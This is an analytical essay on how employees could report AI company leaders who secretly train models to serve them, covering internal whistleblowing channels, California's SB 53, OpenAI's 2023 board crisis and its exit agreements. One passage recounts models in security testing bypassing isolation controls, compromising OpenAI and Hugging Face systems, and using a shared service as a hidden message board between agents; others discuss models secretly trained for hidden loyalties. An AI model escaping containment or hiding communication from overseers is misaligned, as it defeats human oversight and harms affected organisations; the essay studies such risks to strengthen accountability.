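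Engineers seeking a model's help with misuse could privately try different wordings until one worked. They couldn't do that with human colleagues, because each person they asked might remember the request and tell others. Thousands of copies of one model are therefore much weaker protection than thousands of employees. If 1,000 witnesses each had an independent 1% chance of reporting, at least one would almost certainly report (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996). Copies of a model aren't independent, because a single change to its training can stop all of them from reporting.

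Leaders can also change the written rules. Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is too early for Anthropic to make the constitution difficult to amend, because circumstances will change and the company will find things to correct. That is reasonable, but it leaves the rules easier for future leaders to weaken. Publishing the rules helps somewhat, because outsiders may notice if a company deletes a promise that its model will refuse to help its leaders seize power. If the leaders keep the promise in place but secretly train the model to break it, an employee who finds the training data has clear evidence of deception.

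Ordinary models can still make misuse harder by refusing to help, particularly if the chief executive needs an outsider's consent to use a helpful-only one. The plotters would then have to get that consent, retrain a model or do more of the work themselves, and each option could create a new witness or leave a record. This protection depends on access controls, because the company's leaders can change what the model refuses to do.

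The developer's leaders would find it harder to alter a model that another organisation had trained and ran. An outside custodian who held a copy of the company's development log could use such a model to search the log for training data that departed from the published rules. *Whistleblowing and the machine* describes its own proposal as closer to auditing than to whistleblowing. The same is true of this use, because the model would report to its own operator, who had asked it to look, and a person would decide what to do next.

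## How internal reporting channels work and who controls them

An employee who finds the altered training data will probably report it inside the company first. About three-quarters of the people who won awards for tips to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had first raised the problem with their employer, according to the SEC's 2021 report on the programme. *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, cites this figure and a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. The study found that companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits. Internal channels therefore seem to help with ordinary misconduct, though well-run companies may simply encourage more reporting. A report about the chief executive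 is a harder case, because the chief executive may control the office that receives it.

### What the companies have published

When AIWI began a campaign in July 2025 for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, OpenAI was the only frontier developer that had done so, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025). OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, after a scandal over agreements that restricted what departing staff could say. AIWI asked companies to publish their policies first, and then evidence of how well they work, such as how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous and how many whistleblowers later leave the company.

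Anthropic followed in December 2025, publishing its policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), AIWI praised the company for acting without pressure from a regulator or a scandal, although in September California had enacted SB 53, which requires an internal channel. Anthropic had not published its policies on other kinds of misconduct. Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and the French developer Mistral had published nothing or only fragments. OpenAI revised its own policy in January 2026. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

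The campaign may have helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for handling reports public, but AIWI found no major AI company that published figures on outcomes. Outsiders therefore can't check how often the two companies follow their rules.

For Google DeepMind and xAI, the best evidence is what they told a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records these answers, which OpenAI gave before its revision:

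| Company | Was the policy public? | Concerns covered | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Illegal acts, breaches of the safety framework, other credible safety concerns, pressure to compromise safety | Yes, with technical protection |
| Anthropic | No (part of it followed in December) | All of OpenAI's list, plus misleading statements about AI | Yes, with technical protection |
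| Google DeepMind | It pointed to Google's code of conduct | All of OpenAI's list, plus misleading statements about AI | Yes, with technical protection |
| xAI | No | Illegal acts only | Yes, but no technical protection specified |

The institute recorded no answers from Meta, which AIWI credited with only minimal disclosure. AIWI didn't accept Google's code of conduct as a full policy. AIWI cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands, in which Google ranked among the bottom three.

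The narrow scope of xAI's channel could exclude some misuse by leaders. Secretly training a model to favour its owner might break no obvious law until somebody used the model for fraud, so an xAI employee who found the training data could have trouble showing that the channel covered their concern.

All four companies in the table said that their whistleblowing staff could open an investigation without management's approval, even into senior management, and could hire outside experts. That would be a strong safeguard if it works in practice. But these are the companies' own accounts, and being able to open an investigation doesn't give staff the power to decide its outcome.

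### A report's path through OpenAI and Anthropic

Suppose a data engineer outside the chief executive's circle finds training examples that teach the model to protect the chief executive's interests. The engineer faces risks even before reporting them. AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders found that many didn't know about or understand their company's internal reporting channel, and one respondent to its survey felt uncomfortable even asking. A former insider said that managers would automatically learn if someone took part in training on internal whistleblowing. If so, a leader could find out who was curious about the channel before they used it. Training everyone on a fixed schedule would remove that signal.

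OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company report misconduct to a manager, human resources, the legal department, security investigators, the compliance team or an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line. Anthropic wrote its policy for employees and board members, though AIWI interprets it as also covering research partners and outside evaluators. In March 2026 Anthropic posted a revision that added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. An engineer who found a suspicious file could use that to get advice before accusing anyone, but the person who answered would then know that someone had noticed the file.

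OpenAI promises that it can't access metadata that would identify someone who reports anonymously through its Integrity Line, and that it can exchange messages with them without learning their name. Anthropic takes anonymous reports through a tool run by an outside company, NAVEX. Even so, the content of a report can reveal who sent it. If a report concerned a training file that eight people had opened, a chief executive who learned what it was about could get their names from the access log. OpenAI's rules for the EU forbid sharing any information that could reveal the reporter's identity beyond authorised staff, unless the reporter consents or the law requires it. This protects the reporter from the chief executive only if the chief executive isn't among the authorised staff.

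AIWI notes that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally first. Three-quarters of award winners did so, and if that share held for all whistleblowers, retaliation would be about six times as likely after an internal report as after going straight to the regulator (0.95/0.75 ÷ 0.05/0.25 ≈ 6.3). The comparison is rough, because award winners aren't typical of everyone who reports. Part of the difference also arises because an employer can't punish someone for a tip it never hears about.

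OpenAI's compliance team runs the Integrity Line. Before the 2026 revision, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had criticised the company for running its channels through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the accusation. Giving the job to compliance reduces that conflict, but compliance staff still work for the leaders they may have to investigate. OpenAI says it confirms there are no conflicts of interest before assigning a report to a team. This should stop executives from investigating themselves, but OpenAI sets out no separate route for reports about its most senior executives.

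Anthropic promises its staff a choice of who receives their reports, including the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the Responsible Scaling Policy, and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. This is an improvement on the policy AIWI examined in December 2025, which sent such reports to the company's president. But the Responsible Scaling Policy has no matching rule for the chief executive. A report about the chief executive could reach only two executives, both of whom depend on the chief executive for their jobs, unless one of them takes it to the board.

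At OpenAI, a report's classification affects how closely the company looks into it. Credible allegations of misconduct, which includes intentional violations of the company's AI policies and personal use of its resources, go to an investigation team. An "AI safety concern", such as a gap in testing, goes to the compliance team, which reviews it with subject experts. OpenAI says this review isn't a formal investigation. The reviewers try to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may conclude that this has already happened, or pass the concern to senior leadership, the internal safety group or a board committee.

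The difference is reasonable for honest disagreements about risk, but it could help a guilty leader avoid investigation. The engineer has seen only some strange examples and might report them as a safety problem. The compliance team could then ask senior leadership about them, and the chief executive could reply that they belong to an approved research project. The engineer would have a better chance of getting an investigation by reporting the same examples as a suspected deliberate breach of policy.

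**Investigation.** An OpenAI investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved. Because the interviews alert the subjects to the investigation, an investigator would need to copy the training data and access logs first. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to pursue a report that is too vague. Compartmentalisation makes vague reports more likely, but staff can ask an anonymous reporter for more detail through the Integrity Line.

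After reaching a finding, the OpenAI investigator consults colleagues such as human resources and then goes to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action". If the subject is a team leader, that manager probably has no personal stake in the outcome. A chief executive has no manager except the board, and OpenAI doesn't say that the board would fill this role, only that it may notify the board's audit committee, depending on how serious the allegations are. A leader who influenced the judgment of seriousness could keep the case from reaching any director.

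Anthropic leaves less to discretion. It promises to update its board every quarter on reports of possible breaches, including unsubstantiated ones, and to notify the board promptly of any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. An executive who dismissed the engineer's report would still have to tell the board about it within about three months or omit it from the update. Anthropic also commissions an outside review, about once a year, of whether it kept the policy's main procedural promises. A reviewer could discover an omission by comparing the original reports with the updates, but the review doesn't assess whether an investigation reached the right conclusion.

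OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. For some complaints, including retaliation, it may check on the person again 30 to 45 days after closing the case. For a safety concern, it promises only to notify the person when the review is over. Anthropic promises a prompt investigation in its Responsible Scaling Policy but sets no timetable for replies. Deadlines are useful even when the answer is evasive, because if the company misses one, the engineer knows that it may be time to take the evidence elsewhere.

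### The channel that SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports, according to the text in AGORA. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. The company must update the person who reported every month on the status of its investigation and its response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

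The law guarantees this process only to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the term unclear. It could include anyone who works on information security, since stolen model weights can cause such an incident, or it might cover only part of the safety team. LawAI thinks that any employee can most likely use the channel to report a violation of the law, but that contractors generally can't. A covered employee who properly used the channel to report an honest but weakly supported suspicion could still have no claim under that section of the law if the company identified and punished them.

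Outside evaluators are in a worse position. Ganz and Koch note in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that legislators cut protections for them at the last minute. If a company ignores an evaluator's concern, a nondisclosure agreement can prevent the evaluator from taking it even to the company's board.

The law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk limits the channel too. LawAI points out that the definition excludes any cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out. It would not cover a chief executive ordering a model to break into a rival's computers, however large the damage.

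SB 53 also covers accusations against officers and directors. If a covered employee alleges wrongdoing by one of them, the duty to share reports every quarter "shall not apply with respect to that officer or director". The developer must still share the report with the other officers and directors, so someone on the board should learn of an accusation against the chief executive even if the compliance team would prefer to keep quiet.

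But the exception only removes the company's duty to tell the accused person. It doesn't forbid anyone from telling them, and the other officers who receive the report may be the chief executive's allies or subordinates. The exception also depends on what the employee alleges. If an engineer reports strange training data without knowing who ordered it, the report doesn't accuse the chief executive, who would then receive it with the other officers. A leader can therefore gain some protection by keeping their name off a project. The law also doesn't say who must run the process or require them to be independent of management. Legislators could close much of this gap by requiring companies to send every report about possible tampering with a model straight to non-executive directors, and by barring anyone from passing it to a suspect.

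### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

A concern can also reach the right people and be rejected. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The models bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to an internal-only research model.

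Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. The *Times* saw the emails, so there is good evidence for the warning, but the account of what happened afterwards rests on the employees' word.

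A spokesperson said that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same reporting. A better hotline might not have helped, because the warning had already reached top executives. If the employees had gone to the compliance team instead, it would have checked whether the right people were making the decision with enough information. If they were, the team could have closed the matter without judging whether the decision was wise.

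Other signs never reached the people who needed to know about them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared software service as an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board or how much communication between agents mattered. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that a monitoring tool had also raised an alert on 27 June, but that on-call staff decided the test could continue. Unlike the two employees' emails, these signs were handled by people who had no apparent reason to hide them.

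Stronger monitoring might well have helped. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI replayed the events and said in October that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The company had studied the incident closely by then, so the replay was an easier test than the original events.

The two employees were warning about carelessness, and nobody has suggested that the executives were using the models for their own ends. Executives with a secret to protect would have had a much stronger reason to dismiss the emails. Even without such a secret to protect, the company didn't volunteer the exchange. When Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wrote to the company, its reply of 31 August left out the warnings, according to a later letter from Casar and 19 colleagues. In that letter, they also questioned the firing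 of three safety researchers. The public learned of the warnings on 29 September, more than two months after the breach, when the *New York Times* published its report.

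## When insiders reported a chief executive to the board

In November 2023, complaints from two senior insiders led OpenAI's directors to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. The complaints were about his honesty and management, and nobody had accused him of misusing AI. The episode is still the closest thing to a real test of whether insiders can report a frontier developer's leader to people with the power to remove him. Much of the evidence is sworn, because many of those involved testified in Elon Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026.

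### What Sutskever and Murati gave the directors

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, had considered removing Altman for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he testified in October 2025 that he had waited for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". A series of departures eventually produced one, leaving six directors: Altman, Sutskever, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the independent members Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

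Sutskever took his concerns to the independent directors, who asked him for supporting screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He also wrote a similar memo criticising Brockman. Most or perhaps all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

Murati had already complained to Altman himself about constant panic and shifting priorities, in a September 2022 document that Field (2026) describes in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. In her most serious allegation, she testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip OpenAI's internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). When asked, she said she did not think he was telling the truth. She had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior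 company lawyer, heard a different account, and made sure the model went through the safety board's review.

Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email. If Altman had learned of their discussions, Sutskever testified, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also worried that the memos would leak. One section alleged "subtle retaliation" against Murati for her feedback. Sutskever was a co-founder with a seat on the board, and an engineer reporting the same person would have at least as much reason to take such precautions.

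Much of the memo was second-hand. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it, and he didn't ask Kwon about the safety review. Such conversations would have risked alerting Altman, but the reason Sutskever gave was that it hadn't occurred to him to speak to the people named in the memo. He now regards second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". The memo suggested people for the directors to interview, but he didn't know whether they had followed this up.

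### From dismissal to reinstatement

On 16 November the four directors other than Altman and Brockman signed the document dismissing Altman. The next day OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but it gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman, whom the directors had removed as chairman, resigned, and three senior researchers also left, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Fortune (2023) noted that the directors hadn't consulted OpenAI's largest investors.

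Satya Nadella, the chief executive of OpenAI's main partner, Microsoft, testified that within 24 hours his company had done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of the staff, The American Bazaar reported. That weekend OpenAI's directors spoke to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea, and by his account the other directors were much more supportive. The talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

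By then Murati was trying to bring Altman back, and on Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming service Twitch. Their second statement defended the dismissal and cited Altman's "lack of transparency" but again gave no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news article. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

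On 21 November, the directors agreed to reinstate Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor as chairman and the economist Larry Summers. Altman and Taylor set out these terms in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, where Altman told staff that "we didn't lose a single employee".

### Why legal power was not enough

OpenAI's nonprofit board had clear authority over the company, and its independent directors owned no shares, so they wouldn't lose money if the company's value collapsed. But the board couldn't build or run AI models without the staff. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal.

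Hundreds of people who threaten to resign together usually find it hard to follow through, because each needs another job. Microsoft's offer largely solved that problem. It also reduced what the directors could achieve by holding firm, since Altman could have led many of the same people at Microsoft, where OpenAI's board had no authority over him.

Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be contrary to its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in the most contentious remark of the week, that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. In principle she had a point, because a charity set up to protect the public shouldn't preserve a dangerous company regardless of the harm it might do. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would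 agree, but thought it was definitely not true then. Microsoft was ready to hire all of OpenAI's staff, so destroying the company would probably have moved its work elsewhere without stopping it.

Employees also had money at stake. Investors had been about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. The deal resumed after he returned, for up to $1 billion of stock and possibly more, according to Heeter and Clark in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. Split evenly among 770 employees, $1 billion is about $1.3 million each, though other investors could sell too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported that the sale had gone through by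 February 2024. Nobody has established how many people signed the letter for financial reasons. Some no doubt admired Altman or feared for the company, and Sutskever testified that he wasn't worried about losing his own equity.

The directors had given staff little reason to accept the loss. Nadella testified that even he couldn't get clear answers from them about their decision, according to Courthouse News. Publishing the memo might have helped, but its screenshots would probably have identified Murati as their source, and its unchecked claims would have been easy to attack.

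Murati could have spoken up herself. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the dismissal. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati has said she acted quickly because she saw the company might fall apart, and that it probably would have without her efforts. She may well have been right. But the directors had made Murati, their main source of evidence, interim chief executive without securing her public support for the dismissal.

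### The law firm's review and Altman's account

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back, oversaw the review. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents.

OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had described its reasons accurately and had acted within its broad discretion. But the directors had moved on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to answer their concerns. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety, security, finances or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This falls short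 of exonerating him, because it leaves a board free to dismiss him or keep him. Taylor added that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). OpenAI did not publish the full findings, so outsiders can't see how the firm weighed each allegation.

Murati's testimony about the safety board can be reconciled with the finding on product safety if the directors cared less about the risks of that particular model than about whether they could believe Altman. Toner had other reasons to think the board was poorly informed. She testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Directors who learn about their company's best-known product that way are unlikely to notice a hidden change to a model unless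 an insider tells them.

Altman disputes the accusations. At the trial he spoke of "misunderstandings" and said "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also called himself an honest and trustworthy businessperson, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the advisory jury sided with him and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. But those claims were about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding purpose, so the verdict didn't settle whether Altman had been candid with his directors in 2023.

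When OpenAI announced the review's findings, it also announced an anonymous hotline for staff, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and new board committees. In a letter that August, Senator Warren's office (2024) noted that three of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman were gone, and asked how many hotline reports had reached the board. A hotline would have made little difference in 2023, because the complaints came from a director and reached the independent members directly.

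### Who could remove the leader today

The answer varies between companies, mostly because of who holds the votes.

| Company | Who could remove its leader | Main limit on that power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, whose members its nonprofit foundation appoints | Staff and investors could again resist |
| Anthropic | The board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of its members | A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers |
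| Google | Alphabet, the parent company, can replace the head of Google DeepMind; Alphabet's board can dismiss its own chief executive | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, together hold just over half the votes |
| Meta | In practice, nobody without Mark Zuckerberg's consent | Zuckerberg holds most of the votes and can replace the directors |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | In practice, nobody without Musk's consent | Musk holds most of the votes |

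OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025 but kept the nonprofit's oversight, and Microsoft held about 27% of the for-profit company afterwards, according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*. Altman has no controlling block of votes, so a board majority could still dismiss him, using much the same kind of authority as in 2023.

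The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can elect directors who will dismiss the chief executive. Someone with evidence against the chief executive can therefore approach the trustees if the current directors won't act. Having no shares protects the trustees' judgment, as it did for OpenAI's independent directors, but gives them no leverage over employees or investors who side with the chief executive. Another weakness is that shareholders can change the trust, and a popular chief executive might persuade enough of them to do so.

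At Meta and SpaceX, directors who received a convincing report could investigate, resign in public or go to the authorities, but they could not expect to win a vote against the founder. Elizabeth Holmes had similar control at Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company. Founder control could help, but only when the report is about someone else. If the head of Google DeepMind were misusing its models, Page and Brin could support a dismissal even if staff protested, which nobody at OpenAI could do in 2023.

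If AI did most of a developer's research, directors could more easily keep the company running after a mass resignation, but a chief executive who refused to leave could also run it with fewer people.

### What a board would need to act on a report

A board that received the altered training examples in the hypothetical would start with better evidence than OpenAI's directors had. Outside experts could inspect the examples and test the model, whereas a dispute over who told whom what depends largely on whom the directors believe. To use that evidence, directors would need their own lawyers and technical investigators, who could get training records and usage logs without the chief executive's approval.

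The directors could then suspend the chief executive and cut off his access to the models while the investigation continued. Suspension requires less proof than dismissal and gives the accused a chance to reply, which OpenAI's directors did not give their chief executive. It would still alarm staff and investors, so the directors would need a temporary replacement who had seen the evidence and agreed in advance to defend the decision publicly. OpenAI's directors appointed Murati interim chief executive even though she had reportedly told them she didn't want the job unless they could "legitimize" the dismissal.

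Employees and major partners would need an explanation on the first day. It could describe the altered files and identify who was examining them without naming the engineer who found them. Warning a partner in advance could prevent a rival job offer, but it could also alert the chief executive if the partner took his side.

None of this would work if the chief executive could remove the directors during the investigation. Where a founder controls the votes, the board would need a rule that protects the investigating directors until they finish. The rule would have to be in place beforehand, and the founder must not be able to repeal it alone. Founders have little reason to agree to this, so investors would probably have to make it a condition of their funding, or legislators would have to require it.

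## How OpenAI tied departing employees' equity to silence

Former employees of a frontier developer should be freer than current ones to report a leader because they have no salary or promotion there to lose, but many still own shares in the company. From 2019 until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. They also had to keep the promise secret.

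### What leavers had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, earned gradually, that entitled them to a share of its future profits. Employees normally regard equity that has vested in this way as theirs for good, like salary already paid. But OpenAI's paperwork for new employees required anyone who later left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested units. A general release is usually just a promise not to sue over past disputes, so even a careful reader might not have worried about it.

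The document that departing employees actually received went much further. It included a nondisparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024) revealed that this promise lasted for life and that former employees would break the agreement by acknowledging that it existed. They also agreed to settle disputes in private arbitration instead of open court, so a legal fight might not have made the terms public either.

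The secrecy clause made the ban on criticism much harder to detect. Former employees couldn't warn colleagues about the terms before those colleagues resigned, or tell a reporter why they wouldn't comment. Outsiders would have been unable to tell from a former employee's silence whether that person was contented or alarmed.

OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign quickly. In a second report for Vox, based on leaked documents, Piper described two cases in which the exit papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for another week to review them, a company representative insisted on the deadline. When another person wanted two more weeks, a representative warned that refusing to sign "could impact your equity". Employers often pay departing staff for such a promise, but OpenAI offered only equity that they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment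 lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

When one former employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat and told him he would be unable to take part in any future share sale it arranged. The founding documents of the holding company that managed the equity let OpenAI choose who took part in these sales and reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero. An employee fired for reporting the chief executive could therefore have lost all their vested equity, whether or not they signed the exit agreement.

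### Why a ban on selling was almost as serious

OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell their equity on the stock market. CNBC (2024) reported that occasional private share sales, known as tender offers, were the only way for them to turn it into money in the near term. OpenAI decided when to hold these sales and who could take part.

Suppose a former employee holds units worth $2 million on paper but can't sell any until the company lists on a stock exchange. They think there is a 50% chance that it lists in five years, expect to get nothing if it doesn't, and discount future money at 10% a year. The units are then worth about $620,000 to them today (2,000,000 × 0.5 ÷ 1.1⁵), but they can't spend any of that on rent or a lawyer. Wilson (2026) points out in *AI liquidity* that staff at private companies may even owe tax on their shares before they can sell any.

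OpenAI could therefore deprive a critic of most of the benefit of their equity without cancelling any of it. The company told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, but this did not address who could sell or how much. According to Fortune (2024), former employees who joined rivals were at a disadvantage in earlier sales, until OpenAI loosened its rules in June 2024.

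### Kokotajlo's refusal and the press reports

Vox found that most former employees gave in to the pressure. A court might well have refused to enforce what they signed. One signer later received legal advice to that effect, and recalled in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that they had probably never thought about losing equity. But people who did know of the threat had a week to decide whether to risk a fortune on a judge refusing to enforce the contract.

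The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He had nearly $2 million of vested equity at stake. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024), he said that he and his wife had decided, after thinking hard about it, that his freedom to speak was more important. He told OpenAI that he couldn't sign because he thought the policy was unethical. The company accepted his decision, and he left expecting to lose the equity.

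Kokotajlo hadn't signed, so he could publicly confirm what he had given up. Piper had seen the agreement, and her first report, on 17 May 2024, could also cite him by name. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to the company told Piper they understood this to be a change of policy.

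Altman apologised the next day. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, repeated that OpenAI had never used it, and wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Piper's second report, on 22 May, made it harder to believe that he had not known. Altman had signed the holding company's founding papers on 10 April 2023, including the passages on cancelling equity and blocking sales. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day rule in plain language. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret agreement.

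Altman's signature shows that he formally approved the company's power over its former employees' equity. It doesn't prove that he knew about the provision or how staff were using it, since chief executives sometimes sign long legal papers without reading every clause. Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. OpenAI might have dropped it without any press report, but its staff had still been pressing departing employees to sign that spring.

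On 23 May, OpenAI released most of its former employees from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The release did not apply to mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the former employee. OpenAI also promised not to cancel former employees' vested units, including Kokotajlo's, whether or not they had signed.

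*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reports that at least one former employee noticed that OpenAI's release from the ban on criticism had not lifted the duty to keep the agreement's existence secret. That person said nothing publicly until the human resources department gave permission. Another former employee wrote to the company in late May to ask whether it would ever exclude former staff from share sales or force them to sell, CNBC reported. He said he needed answers before he could feel safe from retaliation through his equity.

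### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In a letter dated 1 July 2024, whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the SEC about the agreements. They relied on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which prohibits actions that impede people from communicating with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. Even threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can break the rule. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up any SEC award for a tip.

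The whistleblowers accused OpenAI of the same thing, according to Senator Warren's office. They also alleged that its nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the Commission, and that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Finally, they alleged that OpenAI made people keep the agreements secret even though the agreements broke securities law. They wanted the Commission to act even if OpenAI was already reforming, so that other AI companies would not impose a "code of silence" on their staff.

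OpenAI told a group of senators on 31 July that it had voided the nondisparagement terms for all current and former employees. It also said its employee handbook now made clear that staff could report to any government agency. Senator Warren's office asked which document would prevail if the handbook conflicted with an employment or exit agreement. The answer matters to an engineer who remembers signing a strict contract and has not read the new handbook.

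The SEC doesn't normally comment on complaints, and it doesn't appear to have announced any penalty against OpenAI over the agreements. Even a successful complaint would have protected only communication with the SEC about securities law. Building a hidden loyalty into a model isn't in itself a securities offence, although lying to investors about it could be.

### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had also used nondisparagement terms. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and had begun removing them in June. He also said the company would not enforce existing terms against people who raised safety concerns, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so. He conceded that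 some earlier agreements had been unclear about whether they could.

Losing an offer of severance money is a much weaker threat to a departing employee than losing pay already earned. But someone who accepts the money and keeps quiet is no more useful to a regulator or a reporter than someone silenced by the stronger threat. In October 2024, Anthropic added a promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy that any nondisparagement clause it offered would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose the clause.

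### What leverage remains in 2026

Former employees of both companies still have a duty of confidentiality. An engineer who has left OpenAI can now call the chief executive untrustworthy, but could breach their contract by giving the altered training data to a reporter.

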